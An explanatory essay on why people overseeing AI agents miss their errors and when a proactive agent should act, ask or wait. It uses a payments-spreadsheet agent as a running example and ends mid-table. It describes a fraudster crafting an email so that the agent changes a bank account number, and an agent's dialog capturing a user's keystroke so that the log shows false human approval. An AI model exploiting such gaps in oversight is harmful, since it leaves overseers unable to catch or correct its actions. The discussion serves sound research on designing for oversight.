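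People remember material they have produced themselves better than material they have only read. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf described this generation effect in 1978, and it may explain why people miss the errors of a system they are watching. An officer who decides that an email isn't enough reason to change a supplier's bank account will probably remember the case when a second email arrives, but one who has only read the agent's note about it may not.

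Leaving a person even the last step of a task may help them stay alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which pilots steered, monitored their systems and attacked targets. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided when to release the weapon, while with full automation the computer made that decision too. Pilots who kept the decision responded faster on the monitoring task, which they performed by hand in every condition. This suggests that having a decision to make can keep a person alert more generally. But the officer needs to notice the equivalent of the computer picking the wrong target, which is different from responding quickly to a monitoring signal.

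### A steady record lowers suspicion

The flight simulation also tested what happens when a system fails at the same rate for a long time. In the version Parasuraman and colleagues described in 1992, 24 people each completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions. Each block had sixteen gauge malfunctions. The computer dealt with most of them, and the participant had ten seconds to catch any it missed.

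The computer's reliability never changed for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some members and 9 for the others. For a second group, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable.

Both groups had detected a similar, high proportion of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges without automation. With the automation on, the difference between them was statistically significant in every one of the 12 blocks except the first. After the fourth block, the group with varying reliability was catching more than 80% of the failures, while the detection rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than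 the other. The two groups steered and managed fuel equally well, so the group that caught more failures had not neglected its other tasks.

Participants whose computer missed seven malfunctions per block did not catch a larger share of them than participants whose computer missed two. They had much more reason to check, so this is strong evidence of complacency. With 24 people in four subgroups, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate difference, but it did detect the effect of constancy.

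The researchers explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. The officer has this experience with the payments agent, whose error rate is a steady 2%. The agent also errs less often than the simulated computer did. Participants in the more reliable condition had a failure to catch every five minutes on average, compared with every 25 minutes for an officer who reads every row. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would remain a problem even with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, though they had not tested this.

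Before this experiment, Bainbridge had rejected artificial failures as a way to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. The experiment does not suggest making a good agent worse from time to time.

### Accepting what the computer suggests

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. It overlaps with complacency, which concerns how much a person checks, and some researchers treat the two as parts of the same problem. Automation bias also covers a person who has contrary evidence in view and follows the computer anyway.

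Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as when a finance officer accepts a new account number from an agent although the email containing it came from an unfamiliar address. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the computer didn't point it out. If the agent usually highlights duplicate invoices, the officer may assume that a sheet without highlights has no duplicates.

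People are poor judges of their own susceptibility to a system's errors. In a cockpit simulation by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced the engine to idle.

Some common remedies work less well than hoped. Two-person crews were no better than individuals at detecting problems that the automation had missed, so a second approver may add little if both rely on the same highlights. Training reduced errors of commission but generally not errors of omission, although some training did reduce omissions among student pilots. Making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias in one study. According to the ACM article, people may also decide differently if they see the computer's recommendation before making their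 own assessment, and they are unlikely to recognise this influence.

### Where along the stages the losses grow

A designer needs to know whether the harm increases steadily with automation or starts at a certain point. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level, took over later stages of the task, or both.

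Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment. One condition outranked another only if the difference was statistically significant. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. A positive value means the measure rises as automation increases.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
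| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The team called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that "the higher they are, the farther they fall". The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the loss of awareness is less certain. Awareness fell with automation in five of the eleven experiments, rose in two, and showed no relationship in four.

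The losses were greatest where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. In the payments sheet, the same change is from showing the officer that two account numbers differ to proposing which one to use.

The −0.90 result is weaker than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same team ran both. The boundary makes psychological sense, since someone who still has to choose must think about the choice, but designers should treat it only as a promising hypothesis. Leaving the choice to the officer also does not protect against a wrong match at an earlier stage.

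### Plant operators who did not fit the pattern

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that any of this applied to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they objected that 14 of the 18 experiments had used only students. In one of the other four, military personnel performed tasks outside their expertise.

Professionals are scarcest in the experiments where they matter most, those that measured performance after the automation broke down. Only one of these nine experiments used professionals, a group of air traffic controllers. The meta-analysis recorded no correlation for them, but fewer of them detected a conflict between aircraft when their warning aid failed than when they worked without one. The lack of a correlation in this analysis therefore does not mean that automation did no harm.

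*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) presents simulator research as a test of the lumberjack model. Licensed nuclear operators handled complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator, with four levels of automation for the operating procedures. More automation had no effect on routine performance or workload, and it greatly improved situation awareness.

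The meta-analysts, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defended their model in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accepted that the degree of automation (DOA) had made no difference in the plant simulator, but argued that limits in the simulation, the measures and the results made the conclusion too strong. They have a point about what a fair test requires, because the lumberjack model predicts harm when automation fails, and the results in Jamieson and Skraaning's original critique include no figure for performance after a failure. By 2024 the dispute had widened to include what researchers should count as an automation failure.

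Still, the improved awareness is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that experts can use automation and still know what is happening. One possible reason is that the operators already know the steps in plant procedures, so they can follow the automation as it works through them. Bainbridge had recommended that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. A payments agent that worked through the company's own checklist in the usual order might therefore be easier to oversee than one that chose its own steps. No experiment described here has tested this.

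### Does overseeing an agent wear down the overseer?

In August 2026, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of Data & Society applied this research to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that current agents make the problem worse. Their argument has five premises, some much better supported than others.

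People must oversee agents while they run, because developers can't list every sequence of actions in advance and people who review only the output miss some errors. The fruit-fly analysis supports the claim that reviewing only the output misses errors, but not the need to watch live, because the biologists found the agent's shortcut afterwards.

**Oversight requires situation awareness, critical judgement and knowledge of the work.** Endsley and Kiris found that people with less situation awareness took longer to decide when the expert system failed. Bainbridge's account of what operators keep in mind supports the need for critical judgement and knowledge of the work, though it is based on reasoning from practice rather than measurement.

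**Current agents make those requirements hard to meet.** Users authorise actions, judge whether each step is safe and keep track of a plan while pursuing their own goals. The agent also produces text faster than they can review it. The flight simulation is good evidence for the claim about competing tasks. Mitchell and colleagues also report that experienced programmers trusted a coding agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

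The experiments don't establish that extended use of automation erodes people's ability to detect errors. Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected more malfunctions once it was off, so at least part of their earlier failure came from where they directed their attention. Two hours in a simulator also can't show whether an ability fades over months. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skill and weaker critical thinking, along with early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. But a change in connectivity during essay writing doesn't show that an officer would lose the ability to recognise a forged invoice.

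**Poor oversight may feed back into the agents.** Tired users approve work that is fluent and easy to skim. If developers train on these approvals as a sign of success, their models will produce more such work. This feedback loop is only a potential one, and none of the automation experiments tested it. It is plausible because users already tend to prefer models that agree with them, but it depends on how developers use approval data.

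Together, the experiments give good support to the narrower conclusion that people who supervise steady automation while doing other work catch fewer of its errors than they could. This is enough to justify designing systems with the overseer's attention in mind.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The flight simulation gives them some support because the constant-reliability group failed to adapt during 100 minutes with the automation on, though people might still adapt over months.

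Another objection is that oversight will matter less as agents improve. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated a perfect agent, and that failures are inevitable in systems flexible enough to serve different people. This is reasonable, but a better agent can still more than make up for worse supervision. Suppose the payments agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the officer goes from catching 80% of errors to catching none. The bad rows reaching the bank fall from 1.6 a week to 0.8. The company is better off on average, provided the remaining errors are no more costly than the old ones. That assumption is unsafe if a fraudster is looking for cases the agent gets wrong.

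### From the cockpit to the spreadsheet

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* argues by analogy that aviation's lessons about vigilance, takeover, lost skill and misplaced trust also apply to AI assistants. Some parts of the analogy are better than others.

Complacency appeared in the flight simulation when participants had tasks of their own, as an officer normally does, which makes the comparison closer. But a cockpit crew has a professional duty to monitor the aircraft, while an officer may see the agent as a way to avoid monitoring.

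Errors are probably harder for the officer to notice than for someone watching gauges, because a gauge that moves out of range looks different from a normal one, while a fraudster's account number looks like any other. The officer has to know something about the supplier or read another document to recognise it as wrong. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare faults in plants, and a spreadsheet can have them for duplicate invoices or changed bank details, but no simple rule will detect an invoice for goods that never arrived. Detection rates from gauge-watching may therefore overestimate how often people catch errors of meaning. Endsley and Kiris's finding that understanding suffered more than perception is a further reason for concern.

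Being able to undo the agent's work helps the officer a lot. Participants in the flight simulation had ten seconds to catch a malfunction before it disappeared, but the officer can still correct Monday's error on Thursday. The results on whether people notice failures at all are therefore more relevant to the payments sheet than the results on how quickly they take over.

Undo also lets the officer check the sheet at a quiet time, which deals with divided attention but not with the other causes of missed errors. The officer still hasn't handled the invoices, still remembers months of correct rows, and still has 400 rows to read. And being able to undo an error may encourage the officer to put off looking for it.

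### How much the intermediate levels show

Endsley and Kiris's finding that people did better at intermediate levels of automation is the best experimental evidence for working alongside an agent. It suggests that people who still make part of a decision themselves retain more of the understanding they need when the system fails. In the meta-analysis, the degree of automation in their experiment correlated at −0.84 with both situation awareness and performance after the failure. Workload was unrelated to the degree of automation, so a lighter workload does not explain these declines.

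The students in that study had a single task, and the program stopped helping altogether, whereas the officer has several tasks and an agent that enters a wrong number and keeps working. Taking longer to decide without a program is also a different problem from failing to notice that its advice is wrong.

A follow-up did not reproduce the pattern either. Endsley and David Kaber tested a wider range of levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), again to see whether intermediate levels would keep people involved. In the meta-analysis, that experiment shows almost no correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure. Situation awareness rose with automation (+0.60), and so did workload (+0.80). A rank correlation can miss a peak in the middle of the scale, but Onnasch and her colleagues also doubted that medium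 automation was best as a general rule. They found no degree of automation below which people got its benefits without its drawbacks.

A shared sheet may not be an intermediate level of automation. The experiments varied how much of a single decision the person made, but in a shared sheet the agent can finish 30 rows further down while the officer settles a dispute in row 12. The agent handles those rows at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and then informs the person.

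To get the benefit that Endsley and Kiris found, the officer would need to make a choice in the row itself. The agent could open the supplier's invoice beside the sheet, let the officer enter the account number, and then compare it with the number on file. Communications of the ACM recommends considering this reversal, in which the computer monitors the person, and notes that spelling checkers already work this way. Having the officer enter all 400 numbers would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but the officer could do it for the few suppliers whose bank details have changed that week.

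## Deciding when the agent should act without being asked

Even when an officer makes some of the choices in the sheet, the agent sharing it can start work at any moment. If a supplier emails a new account number, the agent must decide whether to make the change, ask the officer or wait. Horvitz developed a rule for such decisions in 1999 and built it into LookOut, his email assistant. The rule is still in use, but it does not consider whether the user will notice the agent's mistakes.

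### Horvitz's rule

For each message the user opened, LookOut first estimated the probability, p, that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier that Horvitz had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. The rule then compares four outcomes by their utility, a number for how good each one is for the user. The values below are invented to show how the rule applies to the account number.

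| | The officer wants the change | The officer doesn't want it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent makes the change | 1 | 0 |
| The agent waits | 0.4 | 1 |

Waiting keeps some value when the officer wants the change, because the officer can still make it by hand. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

Acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

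Waiting: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.6p

The two are equal when p = 1 / 1.6 = 0.625. Horvitz calls this threshold p*. Above it the agent should act, and below it the agent should wait. For any four utilities,

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

where harm is how much worse acting is than waiting if the user doesn't want the action (here 1), and benefit is how much better acting is if the user does want it (here 0.6).

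The threshold p* depends on the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises p*, and less on a large screen, where a new window covers less of the user's work. A user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to act, which lowers p*. This adjustment is risky in the payments sheet. If a missed change is worth 0 instead of 0.4 at a quarter to four on Thursday, p* falls to 0.5, and the agent acts more readily just when the officer has the least time to check.

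### When asking is best

Asking is usually worth less than doing what the user wants, because it takes the user's time, but more than doing something the user doesn't want. Suppose asking is worth 0.85 if the officer wants the change and 0.8 if not. The agent should then wait if the probability p that the officer wants the change is below 0.31, ask if p is between 0.31 and 0.84, and act if p is above 0.84.

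The middle zone narrows as questions become more disruptive. If the officer is concentrating on a disputed invoice and a question is worth only 0.7 or 0.6, the zone runs from 0.57 to 0.67. If those values fall to 0.6 and 0.5, the zone disappears, and the agent should either act or keep quiet. The calculation assumes that the officer checks the email before answering. If the officer always clicks "yes", asking only delays the action slightly.

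Horvitz also tried to limit the disruption from LookOut's wrong guesses. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. When the user ignored a question, it withdrew after a time that depended on the estimated probability that the user wanted help.

LookOut also delayed its offers until the user was probably ready. Horvitz recorded how long users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves, and found that the time rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used a model of this kind to set the delay. In the payments sheet, a similar delay would let the officer read the supplier's email before seeing the agent's interpretation of it.

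In one setting, LookOut displayed a red check mark when it would have acted, and the user could hover over the icon to see what it would have done. A company could run a payments agent this way for a few weeks and count how often the officer agreed with its proposed actions before letting it change anything.

Agents from 2026 keep the basic structure. *PASK* (2026) describes an agent that chooses at each step between silence, a quick explanation and full assistance by weighing the benefit of help against the harm of a badly timed intervention. The agent in *PRISM* (2026) estimates both whether the user needs help and whether they would accept it. It compares the chance of acceptance with a threshold that depends on the need and on the penalties for false alarms and misses, and it reasons longer only when a case is close to the threshold.

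### The threshold depends on whether anyone is checking

Horvitz assigned a single value to an unwanted action in any given situation. In a shared spreadsheet, that value depends heavily on whether the officer notices the action in time. The extension below is not in Horvitz's paper, and its numbers are illustrative.

Let an unwanted change be worth 0.5 if the officer notices it before four o'clock and −2 if not. Horvitz's own scale runs from 0 to 1, but only the differences between utilities affect the threshold. If the officer notices a share q of unwanted changes, their average value is

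0.5q − 2(1 − q) = 2.5q − 2

In the signal-detection example, the officer's detection rate was 80% in the first week and 30% three months later. When q is 80%, the average is 0 and p* stays at 0.625. When q is 30%, the average is −1.25, the harm of acting rises from 1 to 2.25, and p* rises to 2.25 / 2.85, or about 0.79.

An agent that is 70% sure should therefore make the change in the first week, when acting is worth 0.70 and waiting 0.58. After three months it should wait, because acting is worth only 0.33 and waiting is still worth 0.58. For this agent, waiting is the better choice once the officer notices fewer than 64% of unwanted changes.

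The agent's threshold may also affect how well the officer monitors it. The more rows the agent fills in, the fewer invoices the officer has a reason to open, so an agent that acts more may weaken the monitoring that justified its threshold. The flight simulation provides some evidence for this, but it did not vary how readily the computer took the initiative. Raising the threshold may not restore the monitoring, because an agent with a cleaner record gives the officer less reason to check.

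The agent also cannot infer q from the officer's behaviour, because a change the officer approved looks the same as one the officer never saw. LookOut kept learning from its users, and counted a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar within a set time. A payments agent that assumed the officer wanted every change they didn't reverse would become more confident as the officer checked less. An estimate of acceptance, such as PRISM's, could go wrong in the same way with an officer who accepts everything. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which sets out a framework for deciding whether to act, ask or wait, treats trust, engagement and acceptance as observations to interpret, and warns against automatically maximising them. The company needs a test with deliberately planted errors to measure q.

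### What happened when a coding assistant took the initiative

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared an assistant that waits for requests with two that act without being asked. Eighteen computer science students, with an average of 5.6 years' coding experience, each wrote three small Python programs. They used a different version of the assistant for each program and had up to 30 minutes to write it.

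The PromptOnly version responded to chat messages and to comments in the code. CodeGhost also sent messages and edited the code on its own initiative. Codellaborator did everything CodeGhost did, and also had a visible cursor, showed what it was working on, and could attach conversations to particular lines of code. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how aware they were of the AI's actions and how disruptive it was.

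| Average | PromptOnly | CodeGhost | Codellaborator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to interpret a response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Awareness of what the AI was doing | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Disruption | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |

Participants interpreted responses significantly faster with either proactive version than with PromptOnly, but found both significantly more disruptive. CodeGhost and Codellaborator did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. For awareness, only PromptOnly and CodeGhost differed significantly. Yet according to the paper's abstract, Codellaborator's presence cues and attached conversations reduced disruption and improved awareness. The averages are consistent with that claim, but justifying a second pointer would take stronger evidence.

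Pu and colleagues suggest that participants spent less time interpreting the assistant's responses because the help arrived when it was relevant and so took less effort to understand. But participants may also have read the responses less carefully. The study did not measure whether they caught the assistant's errors, so the shorter interpretation time is not clearly a benefit. Tasks took just under 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between versions.

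The interviews give some reason to worry that the AI's initiative weakens human monitoring, though comments after half-hour tasks can't establish this. Half of the participants came to rely on the AI to write the code and became observers and reviewers. One described "paying less attention to what exactly was being written". Another felt less ownership the more proactive the assistant was. One participant who noticed the AI taking over began giving it one instruction at a time to check each step.

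The assistant ran on a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far behind the models of late 2026. A current model would probably write better code and send fewer pointless messages, but it wouldn't necessarily be easier to keep track of, since a faster and more capable agent can change more of the program at once.

Pu and colleagues recorded 398 times when the assistant took the initiative. Participants engaged with 53.3% of these, for instance by replying or using the code, and ignored or failed to notice 34.7%. The remaining 12.1% disrupted their work. Ignoring a message is harmless if it only offers help, but if the agent has already edited a cell, the edit may go unchecked.

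### Choosing the moment

The 398 occasions came from six triggers, which Pu and colleagues based largely on research into interruptions. Three were task boundaries, when a person finishes one piece of work and turns to the next. The assistant could step in when the programmer completed a block of code, ran the program or pasted several lines. The other three triggers were writing a comment, keeping a passage selected for 15 seconds, and doing nothing for 30 seconds.

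Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, report a five-day field study of a similar assistant, ProAIDE, a feature that offers to improve code quality in a JetBrains code editor. Fifteen professional developers used it in their ordinary work. It offered help after a developer committed code (saved a finished change to the project's history), wrote an ambiguous request to the AI, or declined an edit the AI had proposed.

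| What the programmer had just done | Study | Response to the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pasted several lines | Pu and colleagues | 73% engaged |
| Written a comment | Pu and colleagues | 69% engaged |
| Run the program | Pu and colleagues | 67% engaged |
| Completed a block of code | Pu and colleagues | About 50% ignored |
| Committed code | Kuo and colleagues | 52% engaged |
| Made an ambiguous request | Kuo and colleagues | 46% engaged |
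| Declined an AI edit | Kuo and colleagues | 31% engaged, 62% dismissed |

The percentages are not comparable between the studies, because the field study counted developers as engaged if they only opened the suggestion. Within each study, suggestions at the boundaries mostly did well. One developer in the field study said that after a commit they were "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code". After declining an edit, however, developers already had something else in mind, and one compared the follow-up offer to an advertisement.

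The size of the boundary matters too. Completing a block of code is a boundary, but it happens often, and many of the assistant's messages only acknowledged the block and asked whether the programmer needed anything else. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes a similar complaint about PEARL, an assistant for a game. Four of the ten players objected to unrequested help, and one complained of getting feedback on every change "even though you haven't finished your updates". They rarely objected to the advice itself. In the payments sheet, finishing a row is probably too small a boundary, since it could produce 400 offers a week. Settling a dispute or finishing all of one supplier's invoices would be better.

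An agent can easily misread comments and selections. When writing a comment triggered the agent, participants often engaged with it, but the trigger also caused disruptions because some people write comments as notes to themselves. Some also select text just to concentrate on it. Similarly, an officer who highlights a row may want to keep their place rather than discuss it.

The field evidence is limited. The 229 interventions came from at most 18 computers, and only 8 were still active by the fifth day. Kuo and colleagues give no significance test for the engagement rates, and the difference between the rates for commits and ambiguous requests is small. The agent also offered different kinds of help at different moments, so help after a commit may have been more welcome partly because it was a review.

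Developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to code from proactive sessions and 101.4 seconds in sessions they had started themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign of greater efficiency, but acknowledge that proactive sessions contained more ready-to-apply changes and fewer code examples, which take longer to adapt. As in the laboratory, quick acceptance doesn't show that anyone checked the code, and developers had good reason to check it, since only 27% of them rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable.

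People also disagree about good timing. Three of Pu and colleagues' participants welcomed help after a program error, while two feared it would complicate debugging. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a benchmark for agents in group chats, uses judgements from the participants in each conversation. It allows for several acceptable moments to speak and treats lasting disagreement as meaningful variation. Users should therefore have some say in when an agent interrupts, as they did with LookOut's thresholds. But an officer who is tired of questions might set the agent to act without asking, so the company should decide how sure the agent must be before it acts.

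### Why a pause is a poor sign that help is wanted

Inactivity is an attractive trigger because an agent can detect it without understanding the work. Pu and colleagues included it because interruptions do least harm when mental workload is low, but their participants said that when they stopped typing for a long time, they were usually thinking through a design or a problem. They preferred to try to solve it first and then ask for help themselves. Kuo and colleagues did not test inactivity.

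Luo and colleagues have the best evidence for waiting for a pause. When participants in their puzzle study had a help button, the typical pause before they pressed it was longer than about 92% of the other pauses in the same puzzle. People do tend to pause before asking for help, but it doesn't follow that most pauses mean they want it.

Suppose the officer wants help with 20 of the 400 rows and pauses for at least 30 seconds on 18 of them. The officer also pauses that long on 114 of the other 380 rows, to read an invoice or answer the phone. The officer therefore wants help in only 18 of the 132 pauses, or 14%. That probability is too low to justify even asking a question, which required 31% in the worked example.

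The puzzles also suited a timer unusually well. Each second cost participants a cent, so they had little reason to let their attention wander, and before each puzzle they set the length of the pause themselves. Participants rated the timed helper more helpful, at 5.0 against 4.1 out of 7, but the difference was significant only after adjusting for how often they used help or how far they got. Among participants who had no helper, 10 of the 12 who planned their moves systematically said they would have wanted help only on request, whereas 5 of the 9 who worked by trial and error would have wanted it after failed attempts.

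A pause is more informative when combined with other signs. In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 15 people wrote story outlines while 15 others played the AI, choosing or writing suggestions. These helpers could see the writer's face and screen and hear the writer think aloud. They looked for frowns as well as pauses, and some sent fewer suggestions after the writer rejected several. Eight of the writers said the suggestions were especially useful when they were stuck.

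After a suggestion, people wrote at 1.2 times their average speed for the session. This may overstate the benefit, because writers who are stuck often recover by themselves, and there was no session without suggestions for comparison. Even with so much information, the helpers sometimes interrupted at the wrong time. Writers complained that frequent suggestions broke their concentration, and they felt less autonomous in sessions where they accepted more suggestions. An office agent that sees only the spreadsheet has much less information, and giving it a camera to improve its timing would be intrusive.

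The worst case for oversight is that the officer has stopped typing because they have left the desk. If inactivity triggers a change to the sheet, the agent will tend to act when nobody is watching. The extended rule would then require more confidence when the agent has learned little about what the officer wants. It is safer for the agent to respond to inactivity by preparing a suggestion and holding it until the officer finishes the current piece of work.

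### Where a probability is not enough

Horvitz's rule can only select from the options and goals a designer has given it. Kaur and colleagues argue that mixed-initiative systems generally share this limit, because they regulate who acts within a task but rarely check whether the task description is complete. If the payments agent considers only whether the officer wants a new account number entered, it will never suggest phoning the supplier to find out whether the email is genuine.

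Other people can also manipulate the estimate of p, because it depends partly on text they write. A fraudster can push the agent's estimate to 0.95 by sending a clear, polite and complete request for a change of account. In the extended example, the threshold is only 0.83 even if the officer notices nothing, so the agent would make the change.

*Proactive Service Agents* deals with this by treating permission as a requirement separate from the value calculation, so the agent may not take an unauthorized action, however useful it appears. The framework also allows a limit on the probability of a severe loss. Suppose that p really is 0.95 and the officer catches 30% of unwanted changes. Acting is worth 0.89 and waiting 0.43, but 3.5% of such changes would be unwanted and unnoticed. A company that tolerates at most a 0.1% chance of paying the wrong account would have to forbid the change.

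Research on employees who take the initiative at work makes a similar distinction. According to Kaur and colleagues' account of it, initiative is welcome where a role is flexible and mistakes are correctable, but not in core duties where an error threatens safety or reliability. The payments agent could therefore group invoices or draft a query to a supplier whenever its estimate of p is high enough, but it should not change an account number on its own initiative, however high that estimate is.

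## Dividing the pointer, the keyboard and the document

Suppose the company lets the payments agent draft queries to suppliers on its own initiative. The agent needs somewhere to type them, but a desktop computer normally has one pointer and one keyboard focus (the place where typed characters appear), and the officer is using both to settle a dispute in row 12.

The officer and the agent can take turns with the pointer, which is called traded control. They can also both move it at once while the computer combines their inputs, which is called shared control. The agent can also have its own pointer in the same document, or work in windows behind the one the officer is using.

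| | One pointer, in turns | One pointer, inputs combined | Two visible pointers | Background windows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can act | Whoever has the turn | Both, on the same movement | Both, anywhere in the document | Both, in separate windows |
| How a conflict ends | Whoever has the turn prevails | The stronger input prevails | A rule decides whose edit stays | The pointers can't conflict, but changes to the same file can |
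| What the person sees | The pointer moving by itself | One movement with two causes | The agent's pointer and each edit | Their own work, unless they open the agent's window |
| How the person stops the agent | Takes the pointer back or presses stop | Pushes harder or turns the help off | Presses stop | Presses stop in the agent's own app |

### Taking turns

When the agent and the officer take turns with one pointer, the officer waits while the agent opens the mail program and types the query, then takes the pointer back and returns to row 12. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude's computer use to run in the background on Mac* calls computer use "a lot less helpful" when the user has to give up the cursor. But the wait has an advantage for oversight, because an officer who can't use the computer has less to distract them from watching the agent work. People in the flight simulation who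 had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently.

Problems arise when the officer and the agent both act during the same turn. Suppose the officer types an amount into a cell and, just before they press Enter, the agent opens a dialog box that asks whether to replace a supplier's account number throughout the sheet, with "Yes" preselected. The dialog takes the keyboard focus, so the officer's Enter answers "Yes". The officer may see a box flash up and vanish, and the log will show that a person approved the change.

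The agent's typing can end up in the wrong place in the same way. If the agent clicks a cell and the officer clicks another one before the agent types, the agent's number goes into the officer's cell. Software can prevent most of these collisions by holding back the agent's input while the person is typing and by checking the keyboard focus just before the agent types. An agent that writes to cells through the spreadsheet program's own interface doesn't need that focus.

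The officer can also know whose turn it is and still misjudge what the agent will do. A mode is a state of a system that changes what the same input does. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to turn on the DVD player but turns off the television because the remote is in TV mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a book chapter, defines a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one configuration of a device when it is in another. The chapter treats this as a joint breakdown in which the user loses track of the mode and the system interprets the same input differently in each one.

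A payments agent might have one mode for suggesting changes and another for making them. On Monday the officer switches it to making changes so it can fill in a batch of amounts. On Tuesday the officer asks it to update the bank details from the week's emails, expecting a list of suggestions, and the agent overwrites the account numbers. The risk grows if the agent can switch modes by itself, because the officer can then lose track of which mode it is in without ever changing it.

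Aviation Today adds that some users, including pilots, got so tired of mode errors that they replaced their universal remote with a separate one for each device. Giving the agent a second pointer involves a similar trade-off, with more clutter but fewer mode errors.

### Combining two inputs

Shared control does away with turns. In its simplest form, the computer takes a weighted average of what the person and the agent are doing:

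output = (1 − a) × human input + a × agent input

Here a is the agent's share of control, between 0 and 1. Suppose the officer moves the mouse 100 pixels left, towards a "Hold" button, while the agent's input is 100 pixels right, towards "Pay". If movement to the right is positive and a is 0.3, the pointer moves by

0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × 100 = −40

The pointer goes 40 pixels left, and the mouse seems sluggish. If a is 0.5, the pointer doesn't move. If a is 0.7, it moves 40 pixels right, towards "Pay", although the officer's hand went left. The officer can still move the pointer left by moving the mouse more than about 233 pixels in that direction, provided the agent doesn't increase its own input in response.

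Shared control makes most sense with a control that a person can feel. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, argue for a version in cars, where the automation applies forces to the steering wheel or gas pedal that the driver can feel and either follow or resist. They note that design guidelines commonly recommend that people interact continuously with the automation, know how much authority it has, and keep the final say.

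An ordinary mouse meets these guidelines poorly because it exerts no force on the hand. The officer can only infer what the agent is doing when the pointer goes off course. A single value of *a* is also unlikely to suit a whole task. Smisek and Mugge, who study guidance forces for human operators, make the same point about a fixed strength of guidance, especially in complex tasks. Even for driving, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, by de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, presents the choice between the two as a debate.

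Averaging works only for quantities such as distance or force. If the officer types 1,300 and the agent types 1,200, the average is 1,250, which appears on neither the invoice nor the purchase order. Averaging two account numbers gives either someone else's account number or an invalid one. In the payments sheet, blending could help steer the pointer but could not determine what goes into a cell.

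### Whose action was it?

When a is 0.3, many combinations of inputs could move the pointer 40 pixels left. The officer may have moved 100 pixels left while the agent pulled right, or 57 pixels left while the agent did nothing, or 40 pixels left while the agent did the same. The officer has only a rough idea of how far their own hand moved, so they can easily miss a small contribution from the agent.

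The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. It can be wrong. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people sometimes feel that they did something they didn't do, and sometimes do something without feeling responsible for the outcome.

Coyle, Moore and colleagues, in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), measured how a computer's help affects people's sense of controlling their own actions. They relied on the fact that the time between a deliberate action and its result usually seems shorter than it is, while the time after an involuntary movement tends to seem longer. They had 24 people move a pointer to one of two targets, listen for a beep 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds after reaching it, and estimate the delay. A program pulled the pointer towards the nearer target,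 with the pull set to none, mild, medium or high. At the high setting, the pointer carried on to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

| Help from the computer | Average error in the estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| None | −16.8 milliseconds |
| Mild | −16.3 milliseconds |
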